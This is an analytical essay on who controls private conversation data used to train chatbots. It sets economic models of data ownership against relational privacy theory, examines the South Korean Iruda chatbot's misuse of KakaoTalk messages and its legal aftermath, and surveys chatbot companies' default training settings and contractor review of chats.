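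Other protections rely on taking the thing back. A landlord can recover a field when the lease ends. A weaver who quits takes her labour with her, and if all the weavers walk out, the mill stops. Users who leave a chatbot company together deprive it of future conversations, but it keeps the existing logs and the models it has already trained on them. Deleting a conversation removes one copy from one holder, and engineers find it very hard to remove a message's influence from a trained model.

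The most reliable protections for conversational data therefore apply before anyone copies it. A law can also forbid particular uses of the copies, such as revealing someone's illness to a stranger, but somebody has to notice the violation. A factory inspector could walk into a mill and look for children under nine, whereas an inspector checking whether a company trained on a particular message needs access to the company's records.

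### The case for consumer ownership

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) raises the opposite concern, that companies may share data too little. Suppose every hospital trains software to recognise skin cancer using only pictures of its own patients. The software would improve if all the hospitals used all the pictures, and no hospital would lose any by sharing them. But a hospital that fears its competitors may prefer to keep its pictures to itself.

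In their model, many firms each make their own version of a product, and every unit people consume generates one unit of data. A firm's output is D^η × L, where L is its labour, D is the data it can use and η (eta) measures how much data matters. Doubling labour alone doubles output, and doubling both labour and data more than doubles it. Because data is non-rival, D can include other firms' data.

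Sharing data has two drawbacks in the model. People dislike firms using their data, and this dislike rises with the square of the share of it that firms use. Selling data also increases the chance of what economists call creative destruction, in which a newcomer replaces the firm that sold the data. The firm's owners fear this, but consumers have no reason to, because the product continues under the new owner.

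A firm that owns its customers' data therefore uses all of it internally, whatever the customers would prefer, and sells little to competitors. Consumers who own the data weigh their privacy against the price, and sell to many firms. If the government bans sales, each firm learns only from its own customers. The comparison is with an imaginary planner who chooses whatever is best for everyone. The working-paper version, Jones and Tonetti (2019), gives these results for one set of assumptions:

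| Who controls the data | Share of a firm's data that goes to other firms | Welfare relative to the planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 56% | 1 |
| Consumers | 49% | 0.995 |
| Firms | 13% | 0.925 |
| Nobody may sell | 0% | 0.396 |

A score of 0.925 means that people are as well off as they would be in the planner's economy if they consumed 7.5 per cent less. Tonetti said in the American Economic Association's *Open access* (2020) that a law that lets firms own data but forbids them to share it protects privacy, but "in a really costly way".

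Jones and Tonetti did not intend these figures to measure the real economy. They guessed that data accounts for about 5 per cent of national income, and they assumed that sharing all of one's data with every firm would be as bad as losing 10 per cent of one's consumption. They call their treatment of privacy ad hoc. Their slides from March 2020 give scores of 0.989, 0.892 and 0.343, apparently from other parameter values. The ranking is more robust than the exact scores. When they varied the costs of privacy and creative destruction over a wide range, consumer ownership usually scored higher than firm ownership, and where firm ownership scored higher, the difference was less than 1 per cent.

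A ban scores terribly mostly because the model assumes that it deprives each firm of a huge pool of other firms' data. The planner's economy has about 100,000 firms, and each can use 56 per cent of every other firm's data, so each draws on a pool about 56,000 times as large as its own data. The formula for consumption raises this multiple to the power η/(1 − η), or about 0.064, which gives about 2, so losing the pool cuts consumption roughly in half. Slower growth accounts for most of the remaining loss.

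Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that they treat every firm's data as equally useful to every other firm, and suggest their model better fits a single industry, such as radiology. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* likewise objects that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Personal conversations are not equally useful to every firm. A shoe manufacturer, for example, has no use for a text about a tumour. If only ten other firms could use such a text, the same exponent would give a gain of about 12 per cent instead of 100. The model estimates the loss from reduced privacy at that level of sharing at about 3 per cent. A ban would therefore still be a mistake, but a privacy loss four times as large would reverse the result.

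In Jones and Tonetti's model, it matters whether consumers or firms own the data first, even though either could sell it to the other. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining is easy enough, the outcome is the same whoever owns the thing at the start. Jones and Tonetti assume that his argument fails here because a consumer cannot credibly promise to sell the data to only one firm. The problem does not arise with an apple, because only one person can eat it.

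Jones and Tonetti, in *Consumers should own their data*, call their proposal a "market-based approach to regulation". It is nearly the reverse of Polanyi's approach. Before the factory laws, a mill hand owned her labour and could offer it to any mill in town. Parliament decided that this did not protect her and took away her right to sell more than ten hours of it a day. Consumer ownership would put people who write messages in the position she was in before those laws. This is less alarming than it sounds, because selling a copy takes no time and nobody goes hungry if they can't find a buyer. But if a company could refuse to serve anyone who would not sell, many people would agree just to keep using the service.

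Ownership also works only if people can sell with little effort or expense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about India, where the data protection law gives people control mainly through consent. Consent produces the gains in the model only if people can grant it widely and easily. A person whose messages are worth a few cents to each of thirty developers will not read thirty contracts. She needs an intermediary, and most existing intermediaries act in their own interest. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, seven paid the original creators.

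### Selling information about someone else

Jones and Tonetti cite a survey as evidence that small rewards overcome worries about privacy. Most of the MIT students surveyed were willing to hand over the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. Jones and Tonetti still give privacy substantial weight in their model, but the model leaves out the fact that the students would get the pizza while their friends lost the privacy.

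This is a data externality, the effect of one person's disclosure on what others can learn about someone else. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue that such effects push the price of data below the value people place on their privacy. The following example uses a simplified version of their model.

Anna and Clara are sisters, and a platform wants to estimate a trait of each, such as the risk of an inherited illness. The two traits are jointly normal, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The variance measures the platform's uncertainty. If the platform learns Clara's trait exactly, the variance for Anna's falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so Clara's disclosure removes 64 per cent of the uncertainty about Anna, who has disclosed nothing.

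Suppose each sister values her full privacy at 100. If Clara did not sell her data, Anna would want 100 for her own. But if Anna expects Clara to sell, she expects to lose 64 whatever she does, so she accepts 36 for the rest. Clara reasons in the same way. The platform therefore pays 72 for both sisters' data, which is less than the 100 it would have had to pay for one sister's data alone, and much less than the 200 at which the sisters value their lost privacy.

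The exact numbers assume that each sister's data reveals her trait completely, that her loss is proportional to the uncertainty removed, and that the platform makes an offer the sisters can only accept or refuse. In the paper, each person's data includes random noise, which weakens the effect. With the same correlation and privacy values, the price falls from 50 to about 28.

The most fragile assumption is that each sister expects the other to sell. If each expected the other to refuse, both would turn down a price of 36. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets whichever of these outcomes it prefers, which favors the platform. But the platform can succeed even if the sisters don't expect each other to sell. If it offers Anna 100, she has no reason to refuse, whatever Clara does. Clara knows this, so she accepts 36. The platform then pays 136 in total, still well below 200.

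A low price does not by itself make the sale wasteful. If the platform gained more than 100 from full information about each sister, the sale would create more value than it destroyed, though most of that value would go to the platform. If it gains only 60 from each, it pays 72 for information worth 120 to it and makes a profit of 48, while the sisters lose privacy worth 200. Together, the platform and the sisters are 80 worse off, even though nobody lied and both sisters agreed to the sale.

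Someone who refuses to sell can lose as well. If Clara cares little about privacy and sells, Anna loses 64 and receives nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues extend this to two communities of ten people each. Members of the first value their privacy at slightly less than the platform gains from the information, and members of the second value theirs more highly. By their formula, if the second community values privacy at about three and a half times the platform's gain, a correlation of just 0.1 between members of different communities is enough to make closing the market an improvement.

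A ban on data sales does great harm in Jones and Tonetti's model but can help in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because each model leaves out the effect that drives the other's result. In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers' choices affect only their own privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues do not model the gain when thousands of firms learn from the same data. To choose between the models, a regulator would need to know how much a particular kind of data reveals about other people and how many developers can use it. Neither paper measures this for conversations.

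Competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that it can make matters worse. A tax set separately for each person would work in theory, but they consider it impractical. They prefer a trusted intermediary that transforms each person's data to remove what it reveals about others before the platform receives it. This is feasible for normally distributed numbers, but it is hard to see how it would work for a text in which two friends discuss one friend's tumour, because removing everything about her would leave very little.

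The model fits chatbots less well than advertising, since a developer that trains on Anna's messages is not usually trying to estimate her health. But conversations also create a more direct externality, because each person holds a copy of what everyone said and can hand over all of it, as users did with the private messages used to train the Korean chatbot Iruda. This is the sisters' example with a correlation of 1. A person who expects the other to sell has no privacy left to protect in that conversation and will sell for almost nothing.

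Shared conversations are a serious difficulty for consumer ownership. If either of two friends may sell their conversation, one who wants to keep it private cannot stop the other from selling it. If both have to agree, she can, but selling becomes harder, and Jones and Tonetti's result depends on data being easy to sell. Group chats with thirty members would probably never be sold. That may be a good outcome, but it is close to the ban that consumer ownership was meant to avoid.

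### Viljoen's relational theory

Economists treat the externality as a fault in the price. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Viljoen (2021) argues that it is closer to the whole purpose of the business. Companies collect data about one person mainly to learn about similar people, and then apply what they learn to all of them. She calls these connections between people horizontal relations, and the relation between a person and the company that collects the data a vertical one. Privacy law mostly governs the vertical relation.

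In Viljoen's main example, a company sells police a tool that identifies gang members by their tattoos. The company trains it on photographs that officials took of prisoners, including a man named Adam. Police then use the tool to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam had no real choice about the photograph, so a stronger right to refuse would probably have protected both men. Viljoen then changes the example so that Adam has left the gang, regrets having joined and voluntarily uploads his picture to a website for tattoo enthusiasts, labelled as a gang tattoo, because he hopes it will help to identify other members. Ben is no better off in this version, even though Adam fully consents.

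She also discusses a real case alongside her hypothetical one. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data directly from 270,000 people who had downloaded an app. It used their social networks to obtain the profiles of about 87 million Facebook users, more than 300 for each person who had installed the app. Even if all 270,000 had read and understood the terms, nobody would have asked the other users for their consent.

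Viljoen concludes that individual rights cannot represent interests like Ben's, and that more democratic institutions should decide what data to collect and how to use it. She does not argue for less data in general, because much useful knowledge, in public health for example, also depends on learning about some people from data about others, and giving everyone affected a veto would prevent it. In her view, data collection is wrong when it creates or deepens unequal relations between people, which can happen even when everyone involved has consented.

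Viljoen is right that better consent forms would not help Ben. A democratic institution might not help him either, since many voters would be happy for the police to have a tool that finds gang members, and people with gang tattoos are a small and unpopular group. She answers that democracy here means a standard of equality as well as a vote. That helps, but much would then depend on whoever decides what equality requires, probably a court or a regulator.

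Her argument also gives a reason for non-waivable limits that applies even when no one is too poor or too ill-informed to refuse. A woman who agreed to an eleventh hour in the mill made it harder for the next woman to refuse. Similarly, Clara's sale reduces what Anna can protect, so a limit that Clara could waive would not protect Anna. The case for such a limit is strongest where a disclosure reveals a great deal about people who had no part in it, as genetic data and private conversations do, and weak where it reveals little about them, as a restaurant review does.

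### What copying can use up

Copying a record leaves the original intact, although data goes out of date and test questions for models become useless once developers have trained on them. A woman who texted her friend about a tumour can still lose a lot when her messages are copied.

She can lose secrecy, which depends on who does not know. If her employer reads the message, deleting it from his computer will not make him forget it. Secrecy is also partly shared. When one of the two sisters discloses something, the other has less left to protect. Viljoen discusses earlier scholars who likewise concluded that one person can have privacy only if everyone has some minimum of it. Compensation may pay the woman's rent if she loses her job, but it cannot make the message secret from her employer again.

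Copying also reduces a user's bargaining power. She can refuse to provide her messages, or ask for something in return, until a company has a copy. After that, the company has no reason to pay for them. She can then bargain only with messages she has not yet written, and their value depends on whether developers will still need them.

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) models human evaluation and correction as building up a stock of AI capability, which wears out as tasks, standards and the world change. As long as it wears out at all, the paper argues, some people must keep working to maintain it. Its rough estimate is that this work would eventually occupy 5 to 7 per cent of labour. The paper is about organised work, such as grading a chatbot's answers, and not chats between friends. But the reasoning probably applies in part to such chats, because a chatbot trained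 only on conversations from 2020 would know nothing of recent slang or events.

Developers' continuing need for new data helps people only if they can withhold their data together. One user who stops writing makes no difference to a developer with millions of other users. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* had a union and, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report, obtained a quarter of the revenue from the paper's AI deal. People who text their friends have no such union, and one would be difficult to organise.

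People's willingness to keep speaking can also be depleted, much like a common-pool resource such as a fishery. A fishing boat keeps its whole catch but leaves fewer fish for every boat. Similarly, a company that trains on private messages gets the full benefit, while any loss of trust affects every messaging service and everyone who relies on a friend's advice. Some of that loss may already be visible on public sites. Posting on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow has fallen, for example, although people may also have stopped posting because chatbots answer their questions.

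Purtova and van Maanen think the economics of data misleads lawmakers here. They argue that a law that treats data as the good to provide can only lead to more or better data, even when its stated purpose is privacy. This is too harsh on Jones and Tonetti, who include the harm from lost privacy in their model, and on Acemoglu and colleagues, who show that closing a data market can sometimes improve welfare. But neither model includes people who stop confiding in each other. In both, the traits or purchases that generate the data exist regardless of what companies do with it, and the only choice is how much of it to share.

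If willingness to speak is the scarce resource, limits on use make sense again. People might go back to writing frankly if they believed that companies had stopped training on private messages, just as a fishery can recover if the boats stay in port for part of the year. But people would need a way to check that the companies had stopped.

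## South Korea's Iruda chatbot and the use of private messages

Scatter Lab, the maker of the South Korean relationship-advice app Science of Love, was using its customers' private messages as training data. Customers found out only after the company's chatbot began sending pieces of those messages to strangers. The company had been open about the practice with other programmers and had boasted about its billions of messages in conference talks and interviews, but few customers are likely to have followed these.

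### From relationship advice to a chatbot

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed conversations from KakaoTalk, the messaging service that more than 90 per cent of South Koreans use. A Science of Love customer exported a chat with KakaoTalk's backup function, uploaded it and paid about $4.50. The app looked at how quickly the other person replied, who tended to write first and which phrases and emojis they used, and estimated whether that person had romantic feelings for the customer. Kim (2021) reports in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the app was downloaded 2.3 million times in Korea. Kakao, which runs KakaoTalk, could keep outsiders off its servers, but either person in a chat could still export it.

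On 23 December 2020, Scatter Lab released Iruda, also known as Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people talked to it in less than a month. Oh recounts in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* that within a week, members of a male-dominated forum were discussing how to steer it into sexual conversations. Other users showed that it expressed hatred of lesbians and other minorities. Scatter Lab kept the service running until the complaints extended to privacy, then suspended it on 11 January 2021.

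The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's data protection authority, opened an investigation the next day and announced its decision on 28 April. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English summary of the decision, Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The company also faced accusations of collecting information about more than 200,000 children under 14 without parental consent, since none of its services checked users' ages.

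The commission found eight violations and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that this consisted of a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million won. The violations included collecting children's information without a guardian's consent, processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and keeping the data of customers who had closed their accounts.

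The total comes to about 172 won for each user, or 15 US cents. Scatter Lab had raised more than 6.4 billion won from investors, so it could easily afford to pay. Losing its main product for well over a year probably cost the company more.

### Training and stored replies

Scatter Lab first trained Iruda's model on the 9.4 billion messages to judge which reply suited which remark. It then built a separate database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. When someone wrote to Iruda, the model chose one of these messages and sent it as the reply.

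The second use was much more dangerous because a system that retrieves stored replies repeats people's exact words every time it answers, while a model that has only trained on a message usually doesn't repeat it. If a woman had once texted her address to a boyfriend and the message was in the database, the system could select it as a reply to "Where do you live?" According to *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, a user who asked Iruda for its home address received somebody else's. Kim reports that names and bank account numbers also appeared in its answers.

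According to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, Scatter Lab maintained in its defence that the database held only separate, de-identified sentences, and that the model posed no risk of a leak because it stored data as strings of numbers. The claim about the model was overconfident, and it did not apply to the database, which held readable sentences.

The chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, later told Chae (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the company had removed all letters and numbers from the database. He presumably meant Latin letters, because the messages were in Korean. Such a filter would catch a phone number but miss a name in Korean script. He also dismissed 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots as manipulated or "mosaics". Some may well have been fakes, but the company had admitted during the scandal that its developers had failed to remove some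 personal information, and the commission found that the company had not cleaned the training messages at all.

Scatter Lab also leaked messages separately from the chatbot. From October 2019, more than a year before Iruda's release, until January 2021, it had AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. Korean law lets companies share pseudonymised information, which is data without direct identifiers, unless it includes details that someone could use to identify a particular person. The commission ruled that these messages included such details.

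### Why "new service development" was not consent

Scatter Lab argued that its customers had agreed to this use of their messages. Iruda was a new service, and the privacy policies of both apps listed "new service development" among the purposes for collecting data. The company treated logging in as acceptance of those policies.

The commission rejected the argument. Park (2021) explains why in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, a note in a Korean law journal. Customers could hardly have agreed to a new service that might reveal their conversations to other people, and they could not have predicted from those few words that the company would use their chats to build and run Iruda. This use took away their control over their own information and exposed them to harm they could not foresee. Scatter Lab had therefore used the messages beyond the purpose for which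 it collected them. On this reasoning, someone who uploads a chat to learn whether a man likes her might expect the company to use it to improve its love analysis, but not to send her sentences to strangers.

The first of these reasons depends on messages being exposed, so it would be weaker against a chatbot that trained on them but never repeated them. The second would still apply, because a customer could not have predicted that use either. The commission's chairman, Jong-in Yoon, said that the experts it consulted had disagreed about the case and that the debate had been more intense than ever before.

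Park, a lawyer at a commercial firm, sympathises with the companies. They often think of a use for data long after collecting it, when it is hard to ask everyone again, so they write a broad consent clause at the start, and that breadth makes the consent invalid. As an alternative, Korean law allows companies to pseudonymise the data and use it to develop new services. But Park thinks it is very difficult in practice to find and remove every personal detail from free text, and proposes that legislators define which uses of data are fair and permit them.

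Park is right about the difficulty, but that difficulty also supports the commission's caution. If a company cannot reliably separate a conversation from the people in it, those people still bear the risk, however useful the new service is.

### The person on the other side of the chat

Suppose a woman uploads six months of messages with a man she is seeing to Science of Love to find out how he feels about her. He has never installed the app or accepted its terms, and he probably doesn't know that she uses it. Kim and Oh both point out that Scatter Lab had, at best, the consent of one of the two people in each conversation.

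A clearer clause would have solved the problem for the woman, but not for the man whose messages she shared. Yoon concluded that companies must clearly inform "data subjects" and obtain their explicit consent, and the man is as much a data subject as she is. But Scatter Lab had no direct dealings with him, so the woman would have had to ask whether she could send his messages to a company to find out if he loved her, and very few people would do that. A law requiring his consent for any use of the chat would close down the advice app as well as the chatbot.

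A narrower law could let the woman get advice about the man's messages but forbid the company to reuse them. People have long shown letters to a friend and asked what the writer meant, and an app that analyzes a chat, returns an interpretation and then deletes the chat does something similar. Training on the chat afterwards does not help answer her question. The ban would have to apply even if she agreed to the reuse, because she has no right to give up his privacy.

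Some of the women whose sentences Iruda sent out may, like the man, have had their messages uploaded by a partner. Scatter Lab could get a message written by a woman in her twenties from either her or her boyfriend.

### Deletion, a lawsuit and a new version

On 15 January 2021, four days after suspending Iruda, Scatter Lab promised to discard its database and the trained model once the investigations ended. It would delete the chats that customers had uploaded to the two apps only on request, but it promised not to use them in future conversation models. Most of the other people in the chats did not know that the company had their messages, so they had little chance to request deletion.

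A week later about 400 people sued. Shin (2021), in *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection*, reported that they had also asked the Seoul Eastern District Court to make Scatter Lab preserve the database. Deleting the messages would protect the people who wrote them, but it could also destroy the evidence that the company had used them. By August, Scatter Lab said it had erased all the databases and conversations collected in developing Iruda.

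The court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025, more than four years after they sued. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had failed to obtain clear, meaningful consent. The judges also rejected the company's defences that the data was sufficiently pseudonymised and that training a chatbot was "scientific research" for which the law requires no consent. They awarded up to 400,000 won per person in damages.

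If all 400 original plaintiffs received the maximum, Scatter Lab would owe 160 million won, more than it paid the commission. At that rate, compensating all 600,000 users would cost 240 billion won, far more than the company had ever raised. Most users will receive nothing, because the award covers only those who sued.

Scatter Lab has appealed, as MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* reported. A December 2025 Supreme Court decision in another case may help the company. The court held that people whose information had leaked when hackers attacked a website could not claim compensation for anxiety alone, as The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Leaked in Hacking... Mere Anxiety Not Subject to Compensation* reported. Most of the Iruda plaintiffs may find it hard to show a more concrete loss. But they can argue that the website's operator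 was a victim of the hackers, whereas Scatter Lab chose to use their messages.

Iruda returned in late 2022, a few months after Scatter Lab published an ethics checklist that it had written with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups. While the company was rebuilding the chatbot, Kim Jong-youn told Chae that it was asking Science of Love users for consent again, under new terms, and removing identifying details from their chats. It was also training Iruda to write new sentences instead of sending stored ones. If the database contained "I'm still doing this," for example, the new version might say "I'm working hard."

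This was an improvement because the chatbot was no longer designed to repeat private messages word for word. But a reworded message can still reveal private information, as when "My treatment starts on Monday" becomes "I'm going into hospital next week". Privacy therefore still depended heavily on how well the company had removed personal details from the chats. The new consent came from the app's users, so it did not cover the people they had been writing to.

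### The 2026 amendment

On 20 August 2026 South Korea's National Assembly voted to make it easier to reuse personal information for AI. Until the change takes effect, a company that wants to train on data collected for another purpose must generally get new consent, have another legal basis, or pseudonymise or anonymise the data. According to PIPC's press release *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), the amendment will also let developers use lawfully collected personal information if pseudonymised or anonymised data would not be enough, or if AI development in the public interest requires it.

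The developer must add safeguards and disclose the practice in its privacy policy, and the commission must approve the use. Processing sensitive data that could seriously affect people's rights also requires a risk assessment. The amendment takes effect six months after it is promulgated, so no earlier than February 2027, and the detailed rules have not yet been issued.

None of this is specific to conversations, and it is unclear whether the amendment would have helped Scatter Lab. Collecting young children's data without their parents' consent was unlawful. It is harder to say whether a company lawfully collects a man's messages when his girlfriend uploads them, and much may depend on the answer.

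The amendment also moves the decision from the individual to a public body. The factory laws did this too, but to prohibit bargains that workers might have accepted, while the amendment allows uses of messages that people might have refused. This could benefit the other person in a chat, since the woman who uploads the messages cannot speak for him and the commission could at least consider his interests. He would still have no say, and would have to trust a body that is also responsible for supporting the AI industry. The commission's chairperson, Kyung Hee Song, explained the change partly by the importance of AI to "national competitiveness". The amendment changes an act whose first article, in KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), gives its purpose as protecting people's freedom, rights and dignity.

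### Polanyi's harms and breaches of confidence

Most of what the commission punished was a familiar breach of confidence, which people can object to without a theory of markets. A chatbot that sends someone's address to a stranger does the same wrong as a clinic receptionist who reads a patient's address aloud in the waiting room. The names on GitHub and the files that Scatter Lab kept after customers had left were breaches of the same kind. Hyiu, an activist with the Korean Progressive Network, told Kim that such cases arose from companies' lack of awareness and an absence of regulations. The claim about regulations is only partly right, since the commission found all eight violations under an act already in force.

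Polanyi is more useful for explaining why the breaches happened. Scatter Lab's customers handed over their chats to get advice about one relationship, and the company kept them as raw material for future products. Civic groups objected to this. The Asia Business Daily reported that they were concerned that companies were treating personal information "solely as an economic resource", and that they demanded legal rules that did not depend on a company's goodwill. These groups, the plaintiffs and the commission formed a small countermovement, which secured a fine, a judgment and a redesigned product. The 2026 amendment then relaxed the restriction on reuse that Scatter Lab had broken, so the double movement has not steadily increased protection.

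The women whose addresses leaked suffered the harm to the bearer that Polanyi described for labour, because they still had to live at those addresses. Most of the 100 million stored sentences were probably much less revealing. If Iruda sent a stranger the words "I miss you", nobody could trace them to the woman who wrote them to her boyfriend, and it is hard to say she was worse off. She might still object because she wrote the words for one person, particularly if the stranger was trying to draw the chatbot into a sexual conversation. That objection concerns a breach of confidence and does not depend on any later damage.

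Scatter Lab said Iruda had learned its slurs from the original messages, so remarks that people had made in private reached hundreds of thousands of users. The minorities insulted by the slurs had not had their own secrets exposed, and most had probably never used the apps. Stronger consent requirements for app users would therefore not have helped them, though better filtering would have.

Fraser's version of the argument predicts a general reluctance to confide, which is the hardest harm to find. One reviewer of Science of Love described a fear unlike any they had felt before. Yet about four years after the scandal, Oh wrote that over 90 per cent of the population still used KakaoTalk. This is weak evidence that trust survived, because people can keep an app that everyone else uses but write less in it.

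Despite these harms, some users clearly valued Iruda. Kim Jong-youn described letters from people who had lost what felt like their only friend, including one whose birthday the chatbot had remembered when their parents had not. Textile mills likewise brought people cheap cloth alongside the harms they caused. But Scatter Lab could have paid people to write dialogues for the chatbot. These would have cost far more than the messages it already had and might have sounded less natural, but the writers would have known that strangers would read them.

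## Chatbot companies' default settings for training on chats

Scatter Lab relied on three words in its privacy policies. The largest American chatbot companies tell their users more, and most let them refuse, but they train on consumers' chats by default. The protection this gives depends on whether people know about the setting and can find out what the company does with their chats.

### What the terms allow

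In the Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared 28 documents from six developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, followed its links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to find policies the links had missed. They then sorted the provisions by hand into categories drawn mostly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

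All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its privacy policy does not mention AI training, so the finding relies on a notice inside its chatbot. The study covers only what companies reserve the right to do, so it does not establish whether they trained on any particular chat.

These were the terms at four of the companies in May 2025, updated for a change that Anthropic announced that August:

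| Company | Default for consumer chats | Way to refuse | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on | A setting | Some indefinitely; temporary chats for 30 days |
| Anthropic | Training on (off until September 2025) | A setting | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Google | Training on | Unclear | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user prefers; three years for chats that reviewers have read |
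| Meta | Training on | No clear route | As long as it considers necessary |

It is unclear whether Google offers an opt-out, because King and colleagues list one in their summary but report no clear way to opt out in their discussion. Gemini users can keep a single conversation out of training by starting a temporary chat, which Google stores for three days. Meta also trains on posts, photos and captions from its platforms, but excludes private messages. Companies often revise these terms, and several did so during the study.

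The retention periods have exceptions. Every developer in the study appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Courts can also override a company's promise to delete chats. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*, OpenAI used to erase deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, until a court ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them for a lawsuit brought by The New York Times. Someone who had deleted a conversation about a divorce could no longer count on its being gone. The newspaper later demanded 20 million chats, which OpenAI opposed in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). A spokesperson for the newspaper replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because the samples the court had ordered would be anonymised and covered by a protective order.

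Business customers get better terms than consumers. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on organisations' chats unless the organisation opts in, and the other developers typically exclude them too. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system. The companies presumably made this concession because a bank or hospital would otherwise buy from another company, whereas a single consumer lacks that leverage. The exemption also shows that developers can do without a large body of useful conversations when a customer insists.

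### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to be an exception. Until September 2025 its policy was to train on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, only if the user had explicitly opted in. It had announced the switch to an opt-out that August.

Existing users of Anthropic's free and paid consumer plans saw a pop-up about updated terms, with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below, a switch that allowed Anthropic to train on their chats. The switch was on by default. Users who pressed "Accept" without turning it off agreed to training, and Anthropic could keep their chats for five years. Turning the switch off reduced that period to 30 days.

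The single switch therefore controlled both training and storage. A user could not allow training on her chats and still have them deleted within a month. Anthropic had a practical reason to link the two, since a developer cannot train on chats it has already deleted. But the longer storage adds a risk, because a hacker or litigant may be able to obtain the chats at any time during those five years, even if the model never repeats them.

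A training setting that is on by default would not count as consent under the GDPR, just as a pre-ticked box does not. King and colleagues found that every developer that mentioned the GDPR in its policies relied on legitimate interest rather than consent.

OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues class the wording as guilt-shaming, a design trick that makes people feel bad about refusing. That seems a little harsh, because the label may well be true. But OpenAI states only the benefit there, and users have to look elsewhere for the risks. The researchers needed six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices.

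They also argue that most people never change a default, which is well established for other kinds of settings, but they did not measure how many chatbot users turn training off. Anthropic's change would be an unusually good test of the default's effect, because the same company offered nearly the same product first with training off by default and then with it on. If 5 per cent of users had opted in before the change and 80 per cent stayed in afterwards, most of the difference would come from the default. Anthropic could show how large the effect was by publishing the real figures.

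### Why people leave the default alone

People who dislike a default may still do nothing about it. *Surrendering to Powerlesness* (Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç, 2025) explores why through interviews with 20 Latin American Instagram users, half living in the European Union and half in Latin America. Meta had announced in 2024 that it would train on users' posts, photos and captions, and on the messages they sent to its AI. The interviewers wrote up to ten scenarios based on each person's own posts and asked which uses were acceptable. In one scenario, a bikini selfie from 2018 was used to train an image generator, which its owner could hardly have expected when posting it.

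The answers varied with how identifiable the person was, how private and specific the material was, and how much labour had gone into it. The researchers also describe feelings of powerlessness, and uncertainty about what happens to a photo once a model has trained on it. They helped anyone who wanted to opt out, so participants had more support than ordinary users get.

Meta's procedure at the time gave people some reason to feel powerless. Users in the European Union had to fill in a form that required them to explain how the processing affected them, which is difficult without knowing what training does. Meta promised only to review the request. If it agreed, the objection applied to future processing, and Meta could still use a photo or caption about the person that somebody else had posted. Meta told some artists that it could not process their requests until they showed that its AI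 had produced their personal information. Users in Latin America had no form, so some posted images declaring their refusal. Meta later dropped the compulsory explanation, and it postponed the European change after regulators raised concerns.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these feelings are, and a switch in ChatGPT's settings is much easier to use than Meta's form was. But the problem with other people's posts also applies to chatbots, because someone who turns off training in their own account can still appear in the chats of a friend who left it on.

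### Project Lily

Training on chats can also mean that strangers read them. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI, sometimes as part of whole conversations, and rating the chatbot's replies. Leaked documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as if it were human. Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users did not know about this, and doubted that they would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

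OpenAI responded that it tries to remove personal information before a prompt reaches a reviewer, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. The contractors do not see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses and where the person may live. OpenAI removes details with a model called Privacy Filter, and warns on the model's page that it can miss unusual identifiers. As with Iruda, even a filter that caught every name would leave details that a neighbour might recognise.

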